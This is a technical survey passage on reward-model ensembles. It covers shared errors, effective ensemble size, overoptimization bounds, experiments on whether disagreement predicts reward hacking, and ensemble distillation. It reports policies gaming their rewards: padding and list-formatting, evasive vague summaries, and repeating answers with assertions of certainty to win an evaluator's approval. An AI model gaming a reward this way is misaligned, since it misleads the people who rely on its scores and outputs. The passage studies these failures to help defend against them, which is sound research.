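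Even models from different families make some of the same errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and to none of 530 mathematics problems. Inspection confirmed four of the six errors, and each came from a convention or heuristic that all the models used, such as the same modelling assumption in a chemistry question.

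### The effective number of members

In this model, the correlation between two members' errors is $\rho=\mathrm{Var}(c)/(\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u))$. Averaging reduces the error variance as much as it would with

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. This is the design effect of survey statistics. The five members in the table are worth 4.2 independent ones when 5 percent of the variance is shared, 1.7 at 50 percent and 1.04 at 95 percent. Adding members cannot raise the number above $1/\rho$, so with $\rho=0.5$ even a hundred members are worth less than two.

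*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models, from seven families, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

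The members of most reward model ensembles differ only in their seeds, and their errors may be at least as correlated as those of different models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed to their panel raised its effective size by only 0.11.

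More accurate judges did not make more independent errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 percent accuracy on 400 preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. This effective number does not measure quality, though. Five small open-weight judges had an effective number of 2.77 on the same pairs, but their majority vote was right only 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier models.

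A two-agent triage system in *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) shows how many errors a disagreement alarm can miss. Each agent was wrong on a little under 20 percent of 82,332 cases. Both were wrong on 13.4 percent, 3.5 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Of the system's 17,000 errors, 57 percent occurred when the agents agreed.

### Why scores alone cannot identify a shared error

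Suppose all five members score a response at 3. The response may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 1 and every member overrates it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything calculated from them is also the same.

Afrin and Shihab turn this into a short proof. Take any function $h$ of the response that averages zero, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

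$$q'=q+h,\qquad e_j'=e_j-h .$$

Then $q'+e_j'=q+e_j$, so every score stays the same, while the shared error changes by $h$. Since $h$ could be almost anything, such as a bonus for length, the shared error cannot be determined from the scores alone. Determining it requires either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) predicts a classifier's test error without labels, from the disagreement between training runs. This works if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that 80 percent of the members choose answer A on each of a group of yes-or-no questions, and A is correct on 80 percent of them. Two randomly drawn members then disagree with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$, which is also the probability that a randomly drawn member is wrong.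 But calibration is an assumption about the true answers, and shared errors violate it. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and still wrong on 9 percent of them.

Outside data can remove part of a shared error without changing how much the models disagree. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six language models imitate survey respondents in 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. The models shared 58 percent of the error variance, and about two thirds of the shared part was constant across countries. Estimating this constant part from human answers in seven countries and subtracting it in the other five cut the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. The models' disagreement did not change, because every model received the same correction.

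Disagreement was also better at flagging invalid estimates of the difference between two countries than invalid estimates for a single country. It was higher for an invalid estimate than for a valid one 87 percent of the time for differences and 71 percent of the time for single countries. Zerhoudi attributes this to the constant error, which cancels in a difference. Similarly, in best-of-n, the shared errors that do harm are those that favour some responses to a prompt over others.

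The outside measure has errors of its own. Treating a held-out model's ratings of the responses as the truth adds that model's random errors equally to every member's estimated error, so they look just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that this can be solved by using two outside measures with independent errors and taking the covariance between the members' errors relative to one measure and their errors relative to the other. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, the estimate was 1.63 with a single noisy measure and 0.62 with two.

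Independent measures are hard to find. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need preference models. A held-out model that shares the ensemble's bias is worse still, because it would hide the shared error.

### How far a search can exploit the error

When best-of-n chooses among $K$ candidates by their average score, the selected response's error can be no greater than the largest error among them, so a bound on the largest error limits the damage. Afrin and Shihab assume that the average's error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $v$, which means $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\bar e}]\le e^{\lambda^2v/2}$ for every $\lambda$ (here just a variable in the proof). Roughly, large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$. It follows that

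$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big]\le\frac1\lambda\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\bar e_k}\big]\le\frac{\ln K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. On average, the selected response's score therefore exceeds its true quality by at most this amount, plus any offset the members have on the prompt. Its quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount, and the offset cancels in this second bound.

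For Gaussian errors with $v=0.6$, as in the example with equal variances, the bound is 1.8 points for 16 candidates and 3.4 points for 12,500. With $v=0.96$, it rises to 2.3 and 4.3 points. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates and otherwise depends only on the error of the ensemble's average, so an ensemble can have low disagreement and a high bound.

The bound is also loose. In simulations with Gaussian errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12 percent of its own bound. The square-root-of-log growth is exact for large $K$ only for the largest error among independent Gaussian candidates. No such result covers the error of the response the ensemble selects.

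The result also requires every candidate's error to have a mean of zero and satisfy the sub-Gaussian bound. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, provided that both conditions still hold given the search's history so far. Training a policy can violate the zero-mean condition, because the policy may move towards responses that the ensemble members systematically overrate.

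A policy can do much more damage if extreme errors are more common than the bound assumes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true quality. Such a policy nearly always behaves normally but very rarely gives an enormously overrated response. An open reward model's scores on 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model looked approximately Gaussian, which suggests but does not prove that its errors are light-tailed.

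### What more members can achieve

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* bases its case for averaging on a more optimistic theorem. As the number of members $J$ grows, the true reward from optimizing their average score converges to the true reward from optimizing the true reward directly, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt J$. The theorem assumes that the scores are bounded, that the members are independent draws from one training process, and that the average over all possible training runs equals the true reward.

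The last assumption rules out shared bias. The proof expands the squared error of the average into $J^2$ products of two members' errors. For two different members, the expected product is zero, because their errors are independent and have a mean of zero at every response. Only the $J$ squares remain, so the expected squared error of the average is one member's expected squared error divided by $J$. If the members shared an error, each product of two different members' errors would contribute $\mathrm{Var}(c)$, and the expected squared error would level off at $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ as members were added, as in Afrin and Shihab's formula. The paper leaves systematic bias to future work.

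Even without bias, the guarantee is weak when the KL coefficient $\beta$ is small. For scores between $-B$ and $B$, the constant in front of $1/\sqrt J$ can contain a factor as large as $e^{2B/\beta}$, which is about 485 million for $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested an ensemble of four reward models from three families on responses by two small language models, using a held-out reward model to measure quality. The four were equivalent to 1.56 independent members on one language model's responses and 1.49 on the other's. Noise in the held-out model would make these figures too low, and errors it shared with the ensemble would make them too high.

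With best-of-32 selection, the four members together overstated the selected response's quality by 0.80 points for one generator and 0.69 for the other, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single member. The gap in quality between the selected response and the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 points and from 1.72 to 1.45. These comparisons do not separate the effect of ensemble size from the effect of which members were chosen.

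A second audit used grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Five reward models scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test problems, and the audit compared six rules for choosing among them. The plain average gave a correct answer on 12 problems. The minimum, a disagreement penalty and a weighting based on the error covariances each gave 13, a method that models shared confounders gave 11, and the best single model gave 9. None of these differences from the average was statistically reliable, and a test of this size could hardly have detected a difference of one problem. The candidates came from a model with 360 million parameters that got about 3 percent of its answers right, so often none of the 32 candidates was correct. Overall, the ensemble still beat single members by 2.8 percentage points.

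The last audit was an attempt to derive a guarantee for future searches from measured errors, using the answer check and a held-out reward model as the two outside measures. The median estimated error variance was only 0.017, but with just 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. The guarantee was valid but uninformative, because in all 855 settings it was no better than the largest error the scale permits. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

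### The blind spot of a compressed ensemble

A compressed model learns from the ensemble's scores, which are the same whether the shared error is zero or large. A student network that perfectly copies its teacher's average and disagreement therefore also fails to detect the shared error. With five members and a shared variance of 0.95, the student would learn to output a disagreement of 0.04 beside an average whose error variance is 0.96. Training it on more of the teacher's scores would not help, because they don't contain information about the size of the shared error.

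The student also adds its own errors, which developers can find by comparing its outputs with the full ensemble's on a sample of the policy's responses. This check cannot find errors that the ensemble's members share. Finding those requires human ratings, checkable answers or another outside measure.

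## Experiments on whether disagreement predicts reward hacking

Disagreement reflects only the errors that a reward model doesn't share with the rest of its ensemble. No formula predicts how much of a model's error is of this kind, so researchers have to measure it, ideally by recording both disagreement and true reward for the responses a policy produces as it trains. Few have done this, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that recorded only one of the two, or that recorded both on responses no policy had been optimized to produce.

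### Labeling the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees

An early test by Gleave and Irving involved no policy. They wanted to save human labor, since 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take one person about four years of full-time work. If disagreement marks what a reward model has not learned, labeling the pairs with the most disagreement should improve the model faster than labeling random pairs.

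In one experiment, the labels of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts were hidden, and each selection rule was used to choose 4,096 of them to reveal. Each choice was made from 16 random pairs. Uncertainty sampling picked the pair on which the predicted preference was closest to even. The variance rule picked the pair on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities differed most. Thompson sampling drew one member at random and picked according to that member's highest predicted reward. With a model of 417 million parameters and five training seeds, none of these rules led to significantly better accuracy than picking at random.

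Uncertainty sampling had a weakness, because a prediction near 50 percent may only mean that human raters are split. The variance rule should have avoided it. To test whether the variance itself was at fault, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured each prediction's error as its KL divergence from the oracle's prediction.

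The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three, and the highest was 0.36, for an ensemble of 42. Larger models did slightly better, and the bootstrap made no significant difference. The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated overall, but disagreement among its members only weakly predicted which predictions were wrong.

Gleave and Irving attributed this result to the ensemble members all starting from the same pretrained language model. Choosing data by disagreement had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in an earlier project with simulated robots and Atari games, where the reward models did not share a pretrained model. They also noted that summarization is a narrow task, where random choice may be hard to beat, and that a fixed pool of pairs may contain few very informative ones. A 2026 pilot by Afrin and Shihab used disagreement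 to choose preference data for DPO, but with three training seeds it could neither establish a benefit nor rule one out.

### A ceiling on the correlation

A correlation of 0.36 looks poor, but even perfect uncertainty estimates would not give a correlation of 1. A variance describes how large errors tend to be and does not predict the size of any single one. Suppose the error $e$ on each response is Gaussian with mean zero, and the ensemble reports its variance $v$ exactly. Across responses, $v$ has mean $m$ and variance $V$. Then the covariance between $e^2$ and $v$ is $V$, the variance of $e^2$ is $3V+2m^2$, and

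$$\mathrm{corr}(e^2,v)=\sqrt{\frac{V}{3V+2m^2}}<\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx0.58 .$$

If the standard deviation of $v$ is half its mean, the correlation is only 0.30, even though every variance is correct. This exact limit does not apply to rank correlations like Gleave and Irving's, but they also stay low when the true uncertainty varies little between responses, so their result is weaker evidence against ensembles than it appears.

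*POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of policies and checks its uncertainty estimates by measuring how well variance correlates with squared error. On molecular design benchmarks, where an oracle supplies the true reward, it reports that the estimates are well calibrated. For reward models, it matters more whether high-disagreement responses are worse on average, and whether this still holds once a policy is optimized for high scores.

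### Twenty-five reward models under optimization

The 2023 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues added that search. They used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. Each task had 25 reward models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. A *pretrain ensemble* combined five models from different pretraining runs, while a *fine-tune ensemble* combined five from the same pretraining run that differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

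The models had similar accuracy on familiar data, but their scores diverged on responses that one of them had chosen. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries and scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs, about a quarter smaller than the first model's estimate. Comparing only models from one pretraining run would have revealed less than half of this discrepancy. Larger models did no better, as the gain shrank by 20 percent for the smallest models and 24 percent for the largest when differently pretrained models did the scoring.

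The disagreement also grew during RLHF. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, and fell furthest when the KL penalty was small. It was also lower between models from different pretraining runs. This is good evidence that disagreement rises on average as a policy drifts, but it does not establish that the responses with the most disagreement are the overrated ones.

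Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences. In best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the summary with the highest average score from a pretrain ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models beat the starting model's summary 90 percent of the time. The figure was 87.3 percent for a fine-tune ensemble and 85.3 percent for a single model. Ensembles also did better than single models when the judge was a prompted PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on the preference data. But this judge detected more reward hacking in the RLHF policies than the T5 judge did. The T5 judge probably shared some errors with the reward models, since they all had the same training data.

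### Averaging against penalizing

An ensemble can beat a single model because averaging cancels errors, so a higher win rate does not show that disagreement was useful. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean, so the two effects can be separated. In best-of-n, the penalty made little difference. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate of the smallest pretrain ensemble from 72.1 to 73.1 percent and lowered that of the largest from 90.0 to 89.5. On the assistant task, the win rate was 77.9 percent for a single model, 81.6 percent for the largest pretrain ensemble with the plain mean, and 79.7 percent for the same ensemble with the penalty, which removed about half of the ensemble's gain.

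The differences were larger in RLHF. The table gives the T5 judge's average reward for assistant policies that trained against the smallest reward models.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble: mean | Fine-tune ensemble: mean minus SD | Pretrain ensemble: mean | Pretrain ensemble: mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
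| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At a coefficient of 0.025, the single models led to severe reward hacking, and a fine-tune ensemble barely helped. The pretrain ensemble prevented most of the loss. Subtracting the standard deviation worked better than using the mean alone for the fine-tune ensemble but worse for the pretrain ensemble. Members from different pretraining runs may also disagree about many good responses, which the penalty would then discourage. The researchers also never tuned the penalty's strength, and a smaller penalty might have worked better. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, no collapse occurred even at a coefficient of 0.01, although the single models' results had begun to decline.

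These results weaken the claim that a compressed ensemble must keep its disagreement. A student that had learned only the pretrain ensemble's average would have done better here than one that reproduced the standard deviation and used it as a penalty. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, by contrast, a variance penalty clearly beat the mean, but the ensemble members all came from one pretrained model and learned from simulated labels.

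The evidence from 2026 is also unfavorable to the penalty. In Afrin and Shihab's mathematics audit, penalizing disagreement did not reliably select more correct answers than using the plain average. The researchers also measured how far the selected answer's score overstated its quality. Averaging five models instead of using single models reduced the overstatement considerably. Every alternative to the plain average made the overstatement worse, except a weighting based on the measured error covariances.

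### Hacks that the whole ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then read what the policies were writing and found habits that ensembling had not prevented:

- Assistant policies turned their replies into lists. In the human preference data, about 8 percent of responses had this format, and preferred and rejected responses had it equally often. After RLHF, the share was about 50 percent for the pretrain ensemble and for three of its members.
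- Policies that summarized Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied passages from the post that were also twice as long.
- Policies that learned to avoid factual errors in news summaries wrote less and left out numbers. A short, vague summary contains little that could be false.

The news task benefited least from ensembles, and pretraining diversity made almost no difference there. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that a reward for factuality alone has an exploit so simple that every ensemble member ends up rewarding it.

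The training data plausibly explains the long summaries. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and copied text, so every member could learn both preferences, and RLHF amplified them far beyond anything in the training set. The lists are harder to explain from the data, because people had not favoured them. Eisenstein and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Ensembles give good uncertainty estimates near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, where small differences between members change the prediction. Far from the training data, the members can extrapolate in the same direction and all give a high score. Continued optimisation for higher scores moves the policy away from the boundary and into that region.

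### Why simulated labels gave better results

Coste and colleagues had found that a conservative rule with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization altogether. Eisenstein and colleagues did not find this, likely in part because they used human labels. Any errors in Coste and colleagues' simulated labels were random, so averaging could cancel much of their effect, whereas human raters also have consistent habits that every ensemble member learns.

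The two teams also applied different amounts of optimization. Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence over a single training run, so the policy at a given divergence may not yet have been the highest-scoring one available at that divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each of several fixed KL coefficients, which gave their policies more opportunity to learn responses that the ensemble overrated.

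Neither experiment used large models by present standards, and both left open whether disagreement on a particular response says anything about its quality.

### Quality at low and high disagreement

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured whether disagreement between reward models predicts low-quality responses. They labeled a preference data set with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on it with different seeds. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, disagreement between the two was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05). They then trained another policy to produce responses that the first reward model scored well and the second scored badly. On those responses the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement was strongly associated with lower gold scores. The first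 model gave similar scores to both sets of responses, so its scores alone could not have distinguished them.

Part of the contrast follows from how the researchers found the second set. When two equally accurate models disagree about an ordinary response, the higher score is right about as often as the lower one, so disagreement is a poor indicator of quality. Once a search has fixed the first model's score at a high value, a large disagreement means that the second model's score is low, and the true quality is then likely to be lower than the first model's score. RLHF also trains a policy to get high scores from a reward model, so the policy's responses may come to resemble the second set. But at least early in training, most of them will resemble the first set, where a penalty on disagreement mostly adds noise.

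Bukharin and colleagues therefore used disagreement to repair the reward model instead of penalizing the policy. They added about 1,000 of the responses they had found to the preference data as rejected examples and retrained the reward model. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before becoming worse than the starting model. In the simulated setting, they did as well as or better than policies trained with an ensemble's mean or its mean minus the standard deviation. The improvement came mostly from greater stability, and the best result a policy reached changed little. The procedure took about three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

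The same search worked against three public reward models of 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed in 79 to 100 percent of cases that the responses it found were worse than the ordinary responses they had outscored. One reward model gave high scores to text without punctuation, and another to responses with gibberish in the middle. Large reward models evidently still make gross errors that comparison with a second model can reveal. A search for disagreement cannot find errors that both models share, so it doesn't show how common those errors are. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

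### Evaluators that failed together

Many developers now use general language models as judges, and an ensemble can combine judges from different companies. Their errors might differ more than those of five copies of one model. Rentschler and Roberts tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026). Their policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, solved grade-school mathematics problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of answering "Yes". The researchers had the true answers available for checking but never used them in training.

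With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy at first rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, almost the same as when training used the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer many times and to output text calling it the only logical conclusion. They compare the evaluator's response to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever statement they read.

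They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

The experiment did not measure or penalize disagreement, so it directly tests only averaging. But because the reward averages logarithms, one very low probability reduces it sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31. The reward kept rising anyway, which suggests that few of the exploits received a very low probability from any evaluator. If so, a penalty on disagreement would have had little effect.

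Giving the evaluator a small share of the true answers worked better than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator could see the answers to 10 percent of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it could see 1 percent.

Judges can also agree in rejecting good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Models trained with a lenient judge learned to answer everything, so the researchers made the judges stricter, until they accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers.

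At that strictness, a Qwen judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers that named capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. The Llama model trained with this judge then refused to name 98 percent of such capitals in new questions, although it could name all of them before training. It declined no larger a share of questions overall than it did under an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random, so the usual statistics did not reveal the loss.

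Adding judges did not help. When one of four judges from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve training answers, and the two models trained with it refused to name 85 and 95 percent of the capitals they had known. Pessimism, which lowers scores when judges disagree, would not have corrected this because the judges had already scored good answers too low.

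Disagreement among a single model's own answers was a better signal than disagreement among the judges in the same experiments. Yue and Vance sampled the untrained model repeatedly, then rewarded it for giving its most common answer where the samples mostly agreed and for abstaining where they did not. On average, this came within 0.2 points out of 100 of the true reward from training with the answer key, and the models still answered about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they could get right. The samples' disagreement showed which questions the model could not answer reliably, and so when it should learn to abstain. The judges had to assess answers that were not their own, and they shared a doubt about one kind of question.

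### Following disagreement through a training run

*Pessimism's Paradox*, from June 2026, comes closest to the ideal experiment because it recorded ensemble disagreement and true accuracy during the same training runs. It first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference model and is supposed to be safer. It then trained each policy on grade-school math problems to maximize the average score of three reward models, which had been trained on general chat preferences.

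The paper concludes that the more conservative policies hacked the reward more. As $\beta$ increased, average disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, and the paper's measure of cumulative hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. With only three settings, the hacking values would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, but the paper presents the perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and hacking as statistically significant.

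The measure of hacking is also hard to interpret. The paper divides the proxy reward by the size of its starting value, does the same with accuracy, and subtracts the second from the first. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the proxy overestimates performance. The gap was negative for most of the training, but the paper interprets this as overestimation too, the opposite of what its definition implies. The cumulative measure counts only the moments when the gap was positive.

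Dividing by the starting value is also a problem because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the ratio has no fixed meaning. In one setting the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the measured accuracy started at zero. The formula would then divide by a tiny constant and turn an accuracy of 36 percent into about 3 million.

The paper describes the correlation between disagreement and the gap over time only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". Exact figures would still have been affected by the problems with the gap. The most conservative policy's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative policy's (average cosine distance 0.163 versus 0.175), yet the reward models disagreed more about them. This incidental result is worth following up, because if it holds with more than three policies, disagreement measures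 something other than distance from the training data.

### When the signal has worked and when it has failed

Disagreement has been most useful where something caused the ensemble members to make different errors, such as random label noise or separate pretraining. With separate pretraining, though, much of the benefit came from averaging the members' scores rather than from penalizing disagreement. Disagreement also worked when the search had already produced responses that one model scored high and another scored very low. The reward model that misjudged such a response can be retrained on it, so disagreement is valuable for finding training examples even where subtracting it from the reward works poorly.

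Disagreement has failed as a predictor of reward hacking in two ways. On ordinary responses, where disagreement was low, it had almost no relation to quality, so penalizing it did some harm and brought little benefit. And where the ensemble members shared a learned preference or a weakness, such as a bias toward length or confident assertions, the policy could exploit it without making them disagree. Using judges from different companies did not reliably prevent this.

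Rising disagreement is thus a reason to inspect a policy's responses, but low disagreement does not show that they are good. How often each case occurs is uncertain, largely because none of these studies tracked both disagreement and quality through a full training run with people judging the same responses that the ensemble scored. The studies with human preference labels averaged disagreement over many responses and judged quality mostly with other models. Those that compared disagreement with quality for each response used simulated labels.

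## Distilling an ensemble's spread into one network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which can be an ensemble. Developers run the ensemble on a collection of inputs called the transfer set, record its outputs and train the student to predict them. After training, they need only the student. The ensemble's outputs replace human labels, so the transfer set can contain any inputs the ensemble can process.

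### Learning only the average

Ordinary distillation teaches the student the ensemble's average prediction. Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers, and member $m$ gives answer $k$ the probability $\pi_k^{(m)}$. If $\bar\pi_k$ is the average over the members and $p_k$ is the student's probability, the loss on one input is the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar\pi_k\ln p_k ,$$

which is lowest when $p_k=\bar\pi_k$ for every answer. The members' predictions enter this loss only through their average. In the earlier example, all members output 0.5 on one response pair, while on the other pair half output 0.99 and half 0.01. The student's target is 0.5 both times, so neither a larger student nor more training would help it tell the pairs apart.

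If a student learns an ensemble's average predicted distribution, the entropy of its prediction still measures total uncertainty, but not how much of it is epistemic. A student that learns only a reward ensemble's average score provides no measure of uncertainty.

### Learning a distribution over predictions

Ensemble Distribution Distillation, the method that Malinin and colleagues proposed in 2019, stores every member's prediction for each input in the transfer set instead of averaging them. The student then learns to predict the distribution from which the members' predictions seem to come. For this it uses a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability density to every possible set of probabilities $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K)$:

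$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi;\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_k\Gamma(\alpha_k)}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^{\alpha_k-1},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_k\alpha_k .$$

$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The average probability of answer $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, and the total $\alpha_0$ determines how tightly the predictions cluster around the average. With two answers, $\alpha=(50,50)$ puts nearly all predictions between 0.4 and 0.6, $(1,1)$ spreads them evenly from 0 to 1, and $(0.1,0.1)$ puts most of them near 0 or 1. The average is 0.5 in each case.

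For each input, the student outputs the $K$ parameters $\alpha_k$. Training adjusts it to make the members' stored predictions as likely as possible, so the loss on one input is

$$L=-\frac1M\sum_m\ln\mathrm{Dir}(\pi^{(m)};\alpha)=\sum_k\ln\Gamma(\alpha_k)-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)-\sum_k(\alpha_k-1)\,\frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_k^{(m)} .$$

The student computes each parameter as $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is one of the network's $K$ raw outputs, or logits. An ordinary classifier also has $K$ logits, so the student is no larger than one member of the ensemble.

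A single forward pass then gives both kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the probabilities $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$ is the total uncertainty, and the expected data uncertainty is

$$\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\psi(\alpha_k+1)\big),$$

where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. The difference between the two is the epistemic part.

On the response pair where every member outputs 0.5, the likelihood keeps rising as $\alpha_0$ grows, so the student learns an epistemic uncertainty near zero. On the pair where members split between 0.01 and 0.99, the likelihood is highest at $\alpha_1=\alpha_2\approx0.24$, which gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.43 nats. The student can therefore tell the two pairs apart, but even a perfectly trained student would underestimate the ensemble's 0.64 nats on the second pair by about a third, because no Dirichlet distribution has narrow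 peaks at 0.01 and 0.99.

Malinin and colleagues found the opposite error in their image experiments, where the students reported more uncertainty than the ensemble on unfamiliar images. One likely cause is that the loss heavily penalizes a student that gives any member's prediction a very low density, so the student learns a distribution that is too wide. The students still ranked unfamiliar images as more uncertain than familiar ones, which is enough for a drift alarm. A conservative reward also depends on the size of the uncertainty, so developers would have to retune its uncertainty penalty for such a student.

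### Confident members and long lists of answers

The Dirichlet loss is hard to minimize when the members are nearly certain, as they usually are on their own training data. Each member's prediction then has one probability close to 1 and the rest close to 0, and an untrained student's distribution puts very little density near such predictions. Malinin and colleagues reduce this mismatch with temperature annealing, which divides the logits of both the members and the student by a temperature $T$ that falls gradually to 1 during training. If a member's two logits differ by 10, it gives the likelier answer a probability of 0.99995 at $T=1$ but only 0.73 at $T=10$. The student therefore learns first from softer predictions, which are also more alike across members.

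The result depends heavily on this schedule, as Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) show in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*. They distilled ensembles of five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. The Dirichlet student reached an accuracy of 74.6 percent with the training settings they used for other students, and 91.1 percent with annealing from $T=10$ and a special learning-rate schedule. With a pretrained backbone, however, it reached only 80.4 percent even with these changes, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, while a student trained on the ensemble's average prediction reached 92.0 percent.

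Many possible answers cause a further problem, which Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) analyze in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=\alpha_k\Big(\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\alpha_0)-\frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_k^{(m)}\Big).$$

In an example with 1,000 answers, the untrained student has every $\alpha_k=1$, and each ensemble member gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the others. The gradient is about −7.5 for the right answer and 8.6 for each of the 999 wrong ones. The right answer therefore accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the total gradient magnitude, compared with half in ordinary distillation, so training mostly fits the tiny probabilities of the wrong answers.

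Ryabinin and colleagues replace the members' predictions with a single target, a "proxy" Dirichlet distribution with parameters

$$\beta_k=\bar\pi_k\beta_0+1,\qquad \beta_0=\frac{K-1}{2\sum_k\bar\pi_k\big(\ln\bar\pi_k-\frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_k^{(m)}\big)} .$$

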